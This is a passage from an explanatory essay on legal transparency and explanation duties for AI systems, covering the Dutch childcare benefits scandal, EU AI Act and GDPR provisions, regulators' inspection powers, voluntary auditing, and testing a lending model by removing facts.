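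Their main example is a scandal in the Netherlands, where the tax authorities used a learning algorithm to help assess claims for childcare benefits. The algorithm disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and thousands of children went into foster care. When victims tried to challenge the system, officials told them they could not access its inputs, and reportedly justified decisions by citing the algorithm.

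Busuioc and colleagues accept that raw documents are harder to understand than a good explanation, and that disclosure alone does not hold anyone to account. But they point out that journalists, lawyers and campaign groups can read the documents on citizens' behalf and report problems. A company also has fewer opportunities to slant a dataset or the minutes of a meeting than a summary it writes for disclosure.

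Experiments by Bordt and colleagues support the charge about manipulation. They found that a company could choose among many explanations of one decision without lying. The proposed remedy works less well for learned models because a file of weights, unlike minutes, is uninformative until someone runs it. "Seeing for yourself" then mostly means testing the model, so the public needs access to a working copy, along with the data and the test results. Many companies will not give the public that access.

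One reply is to give a regulator access in confidence, as the Court of Justice did with trade secrets. Busuioc and colleagues were writing about the 2021 draft of the AI Act. Under the final law, national authorities can demand a high-risk system's documentation and training data. They can ask for the source code only if testing and documents have not been enough, which is reasonable because the code is usually the least informative.

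The Commission has had its own powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, who may ask for access to the model and its source code. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's sale and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

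The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that deals with AI, new powers over many systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot, and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The office can inspect these providers remotely or on site. It can also ask them for information, either by simple request or by formal decision. A company may ignore a simple request, but a false answer can lead to a fine. Under a formal decision, an incomplete answer can also lead to a fine.

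These powers answer much of the objection, because an official who can run the model does not have to believe the company's account of it. METR's voluntary access after the Hugging Face incident was more limited and did not include the main model. But the public still has to take the regulator's word, and that may not be enough. In the Dutch case, the organisation that misused the algorithm was part of the state. Publishing error rates for each group of claimants would have let outsiders notice the pattern without revealing anyone's file.

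Independent auditors are another possible check. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The commitments are voluntary, and the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before knowing what those standards require. An auditor the company selects and pays also has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditing has the same weakness, but there the law requires the audit, sets the standards and punishes auditors who ignore them. The usefulness of the AI audits will depend mainly on whether the auditors can run the models and publish what they find.

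### Does the law ask for the impossible?

None of these laws requires an account of a large model that is both completely faithful and understandable to a person. Such an account may not be achievable, and Rao, and separately Suzuki and Wang, have proved theorems about the conflict between faithfulness and understandability.

| Wording | What it is for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "Sufficiently transparent" (AI Act, Article 13) | Lets a deployer interpret the output and use it properly | Any need to follow the calculation |
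| "Meaningful information about the logic involved" (GDPR, Article 15) | Lets a person understand a decision and contest it | The full algorithm |
| "Clear and meaningful explanations" (AI Act, Article 86) | Tells a person what part the AI played and what mainly decided her case | Everything except the main elements |

Each phrase bases its standard on what somebody needs to do with the information. A hospital can use a scanner properly if it knows the scanner's error rates and the kinds of image it handles poorly. The California laws are even easier to obey because they require summaries of data and descriptions of procedures, which the company already has or could write.

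The hardest requirement comes from the court's phrase "actually applied", which rules out an explanation that is clear but false. In *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, Douglas (2025) concludes that the right to an explanation is workable only for interpretable models. Douglas argues that methods such as LIME and SHAP only approximate a complex model, so nobody can rely on them to overturn an unfair decision. Douglas would allow fully automated decisions only when the model is interpretable. The European Commission seems to concede the difficulty on its *AI Act* page, where it describes the reasons behind an AI system's decision as often impossible to discover. The Commission gives this as a reason for the law, which is odd if the law requires companies to discover those reasons.

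Douglas is right about approximations, but a company can get true answers to narrower questions. Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess applications, and a refused applicant's file contains 40 facts. The bank can rerun the model with each fact removed in turn, which takes 40 runs, or 400 if the answers vary and it repeats each test ten times. If removing her second loan turns most refusals into approvals, the bank can truthfully tell her so. If two facts would each have been enough for a refusal, removing either one alone will change nothing, and the bank will have to try all 780 pairs. This is tedious but costs less than a lawsuit. The result would not describe how the network works, and a court might want more about the "principles" than a list of such tests.

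A bank that can't give even this much would have to use a different model, because the ruling makes no exemption for complexity. That restriction is real but modest for lending, where readable models often predict about as well as opaque ones. It would be more serious in a field where only a deep network performs well enough. Even there, the GDPR's rules on explanation cover significant automated decisions about people, and Article 86 covers only the uses on the Act's list, so neither would require a translation service to explain its choice of words.

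The company that must give the explanation often does not control the model, which is the more practical obstacle. Article 86 makes the deployer responsible for explaining, but a bank that rents a language model can rerun an applicant's file only while the supplier keeps the version it used available.
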